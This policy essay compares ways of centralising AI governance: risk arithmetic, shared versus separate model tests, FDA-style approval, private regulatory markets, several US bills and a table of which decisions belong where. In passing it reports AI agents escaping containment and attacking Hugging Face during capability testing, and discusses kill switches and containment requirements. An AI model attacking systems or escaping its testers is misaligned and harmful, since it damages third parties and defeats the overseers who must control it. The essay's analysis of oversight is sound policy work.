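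The claim about AI is better supported for some failures than for others. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is already irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. A disease designed with a model's help could spread well beyond the country that failed to regulate the model. The evidence is thinnest for a permanent loss of human control. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations said that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They cited the summer's escapes, but the attack on Hugging Face ended after two and a half days with limited damage. It is therefore better evidence that containment can fail than that a failure would be permanent.

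Small risks add up when several developers take them repeatedly. Suppose six developers each take ten risky steps a year, such as starting a very large training run or giving a model control of more computer systems. If each of the 60 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45 per cent. If the risk per step is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 6 per cent. A developer that considered only its own ten steps would then see a yearly risk of about 1 per cent and might accept it, although the public faces the 6 per cent risk from all six developers.

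Experience would reveal the true risk far too slowly. By the rule of three, developers would have to take 3,000 steps without a disaster to show that the risk per step was below 0.1 per cent, which would take 50 years at 60 steps a year. If the risk per step were really 1 per cent, there would be a 95 per cent chance of a disaster within the first five years.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that regulators can assign probabilities to many of AI's risks or even list them all. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. If the developers shared every flaw and their six models always failed together, the chance of any disaster in a year would fall from 45 to about 10 per cent, but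 each disaster would involve all six.

### When the central rule is wrong

When a central body decides for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the stress tests meant to show whether financial firms could survive a crisis. Before 2008, these tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

How much this matters depends on whether a single failure is enough to cause the harm. Suppose six developers have each trained a model with the same dangerous flaw, and any test has a 10 per cent chance of missing the flaw. The developers' own tests fail independently, but a test the centre prescribes gives the same result for all six models.

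| Who tests | Chance that at least one flawed model passes | Chance that all six pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, with its own test | 47% | 1 in a million |
| Everyone, with the centre's test | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone, with both tests | 4.7% | 1 in 10 million |

If one model is enough to cause a pandemic, the common test is much safer than six separate ones. If the flaw only produces wrong insurance letters, separate tests have an advantage, because they will almost never let all six models through and an insurer can switch to a better one. Using both is safest in either case, but developers have to keep designing their own tests, since the benefit disappears if they copy the centre's.

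A central rule can also forbid too much. A ban on models that find software flaws would take them away from criminals, but also from hospitals trying to repair their systems. Carpenter and Ezell caution that imagining the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive rule, and that regulators should also consider how people would respond to an emerging danger. A nationwide ban is also hard to correct, because it leaves nobody who could show it was unnecessary by doing the forbidden thing safely.

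### Minimum rules for AI

Experimentalists can reply that their regimes never left everything to trial and error. American nuclear operators, for example, adapt their practices within mandatory design requirements, and the regulator can shut down a plant.

The comparison is imperfect because engineers know a great deal about what makes a reactor core melt, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes an advanced model dangerous. A centre would have to set minimum rules for AI while still uncertain about the dangers, and revise them later. It could start with matters people already understand, such as who can copy a model's weights, whether a test computer can reach the internet, and how fast somebody can stop a job.

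Security and containment requirements have to be in place before testing, because tests can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented the attack. A developer should have to show that its test environment is secure before running such a test.

Tests should come before decisions that are hard to reverse. Before training a model, a developer can test the previous one and check that its own security would be good enough for a more capable one. It should test the new model before staff use it widely, and again before customers do. The strictest standard should apply to publishing the weights, because the developer cannot undo it.

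Halting a model takes both the technical means and the authority to use them. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would probably come too late to stop an escape in progress, since OpenAI needed hours to stop its own job in September. Automatic controls inside the company matter more in the first minutes, while the government's power is more useful against a developer that refuses to stop or wants to restart too soon.

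Finally, there must be a penalty default for developers that refuse review. The obvious one is to bar them from training or releasing models above a certain level. This threat is more believable than a threat to close the whole industry, because it affects only one company, whose customers can turn to its competitors. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law, contains a similar rule. If there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is good enough, development or deployment stops until the dispute is settled. This gives the developer a reason to produce its evidence quickly.

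### Approval before release

The best-known way to give a centre such powers is to copy how the FDA approves new drugs. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it.

The two parts strengthen each other. A drug company tests more than it would choose to because it can't sell a drug without following the FDA's testing rules. It also has reason to keep the regulator's trust, because it earns most from its newest drugs and will need approval for the next one. AI developers might behave similarly, since they too depend on a stream of new products.

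But this method suits drugs better than AI. A molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change would make it a new model needing approval. Researchers have measured for decades how drugs damage the liver, so they know what to look for and how often to expect it. A failed drug can also be stored safely, but an unreleased model can do damage if somebody steals it or it escapes. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should also have to approve large training runs and the data centres that host them.

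Enforcement may be easier than it sounds. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting it out could notice an unreported run, and a regulator can watch a handful of developers closely. Enforcement will get harder if dangerous models become cheap to train.

Approval also requires work after the decision. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Close supervision takes many people. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

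Carpenter suggests that governments could try parts of approval regulation, learn from them and reverse them if necessary, and that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. This fits experimentalism well, and it also favours starting with strict rules where the harm would be permanent. A government can relax an unnecessary rule after losing some time and some benefits, but adding a necessary rule after a disaster will not recover what was lost. The argument for starting strictly is weaker if rules tend to stay in force, like Dorf and Sabel's list of construction safety equipment.

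The United States already has an informal version of approval. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases under criteria it has not specified. Carpenter defines approval as a veto combined with a known set of tests, and this arrangement has only the veto. Developers can learn little from a refusal if they aren't told which test their model failed.

### One department or a market of private regulators

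A country could go further and put AI under a single department. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). One department could receive every incident report and order a developer to act without first establishing which sector the risk belongs to. But it would know less about hospitals than a health regulator does, and companies might find one agency easier to influence than many, as Mulligan and Bamberger fear. A permanent ban also leaves no room for revision, though its supporters can reply that revision is useless if the first mistake is too severe to recover from.

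Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose dividing regulatory work among private firms. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their plan, a government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions or no unjustified discrimination in hiring. It would license private regulators that showed they could achieve these outcomes, and require companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would audit their results. Different governments could set different goals.

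For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems handled them. The regulator could serve banks in several countries if each country licensed it. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be regulated if a country used licensed private regulators for frontier models.

Regulatory markets, in which companies choose their own regulator, are promising where outcomes are frequent and visible. A government can compare two regulators of hiring software by looking at which applicants employers reject. It cannot compare two regulators of pandemic risk this way, because both will probably have perfect records until one fails disastrously. When nobody can tell which regulator is better, companies have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest or most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets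 will not suit every problem.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, hope for something similar. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom called for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". ARI is more cautious because it thinks no healthy market exists yet. Under its plan, government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, each developer would choose a private verifier to work alongside the examiners, and eventually the government could assign a second private verifier instead of examining everything itself. Fees would pass through a public fund, and verifiers could earn only a limited share of their income from any one developer. Private verifiers would check only whether a developer had followed its safety framework, while the government would always judge whether the framework was good enough.

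The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that direct government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers. That is also too few customers to support much competition among private assessors.

### How much to centralise globally

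Dangerous models cross borders, so the same choice arises between countries. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to examine it in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020). A single international body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work. A well-designed one could also keep policies consistent and stop governments from choosing whichever forum suits them.

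A large institution, however, may be slow and may break down when circumstances change. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept. Smaller bodies can sometimes organise themselves, and a choice of forums can be useful. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that an institution's design matters more than whether it is centralised. A good central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but locking in a bad one could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

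Their analysis supports starting with a narrow international agreement. The United States and Britain refused to sign even a general statement in Paris in 2025, so they are unlikely to accept a world licensing agency soon. Countries could more easily agree to warn one another about escapes and recognise a common minimum standard for containment. National law would govern chatbots, hiring and schools, because mistakes in those areas are easier to correct and people want different things.

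### Which powers the American proposals would give the centre

In September 2026, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December, three bills more ambitious than those two were under discussion, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI and ARI have also published their own plans.

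| Proposal | Who examines models | Power to stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Release requires approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release or give emergency orders | Stay in force |
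| OpenAI's plan | A federal testing centre, plus certified private assessors | None over releases; the developer decides | Federal law overrides them on frontier safety |
| ARI's plan | Government examiners, with private verifiers later | Emergency orders can halt development, internal use or release | Stay in force |

The bills differ most in who sets the standard. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers might judge developers largely by the developers' own rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to approval regulation. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet the government's standards before a company used them internally or released them, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety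 Legislation* (2026), the bill's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would give reviewers time to catch up. But most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, and at METR's current estimate, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. The emergency powers, which would apply almost immediately, would have to suffice until then.

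OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a central body, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response. OpenAI also wants yearly audits, protected model weights and penalties for companies that break their reporting and safety duties. It once advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

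If CAISI missed its deadline under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model anyway, even if CAISI was late because it lacked staff or computers. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the requirement therefore binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. This reverses the penalty default. Under approval regulation, a developer suffers when the regulator is short of staff and so has a reason to want a well-funded one, whereas under OpenAI's rule a developer that dislikes scrutiny benefits from a weak regulator. OpenAI says that CAISI should have enough money and expertise before it takes on the job, and a deadline protects developers from endless delay. A compromise would let the regulator extend the deadline if it gave a specific safety reason.

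OpenAI published its plan in June 2026, a month before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack also exposed a gap in the plan. The plan would require evaluation before public release and would require companies to report incidents "involving deployed models". Neither duty clearly covers a research model that was still in testing and OpenAI never planned to release.

ARI's plan is the closest to experimentalism with a strong centre. Developers would write safety frameworks, examiners would report their findings, and the regulator would use these findings to raise the minimum standard each cycle. Developers would also report quarterly, and within four business days of a major change, on how far they had automated their own research. A truthful disclosure alone would never bring a penalty, which would remove one reason to hide bad news.

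An emergency order under ARI's plan would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This requirement guards against officials who want to punish a company for other reasons, though such evidence may be hard to find for a danger nobody has seen before. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

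ARI would not let the level of protection fall from one cycle to the next. This would stop developers from weakening their promises when a competitor gets ahead. The rule could also preserve a mistake, although ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if better safety methods kept the public equally safe.

### Sorting the decisions

The centre should make a decision if one local unit's mistake could permanently harm people outside it, or if a unit could escape review by setting its own limits. Local units should pool a decision if they can act on a problem but none has enough evidence to understand it alone, or if their rules have to be compatible. A decision can stay local if mistakes would mainly affect people the unit answers to and the unit can correct those mistakes. The centre should still revise these rules as it learns from tests, near misses and reports.

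| Decision | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How a hospital checks letters that AI drafts | Local | Staff know the work, can find errors and can change the procedure |
| Whether a school district uses AI tutors | Local | Residents see most of the results and can reverse the choice |
| How states regulate therapy chatbots | Local, with common measures | Services can differ between states, so comparison is informative |
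| Which methods a developer uses beyond the minimum | Local | Different methods reduce the chance that everyone misses the same flaw |
| What counts as an incident and what a report contains | Pooled | Reports are comparable only if everyone records similar things |
| How to trace and fix a flaw in many products | Pooled | Each sector sees a few cases, and the developer has to make the repair |
| How agents from different companies deal with one another | Pooled | No single owner can set rules for the others |
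| Which capability measures every developer reports | Pooled, then set by the centre | Developers know the tests best but could choose flattering ones |
| How to protect weights and contain models during tests | Central minimum | A theft or escape can harm outsiders before any release |
| Whether a highly dangerous model may go into use | Central | One developer's mistake could be enough for a disaster |
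| Whether anyone may publish such a model's weights | Central | Nobody can recall the copies |
| When to halt a developer that will not stop | Central | The developer bears only part of the risk and may gain from continuing |
| What happens to a developer that refuses review | Central | A unit that sets its own penalty has no reason to cooperate |
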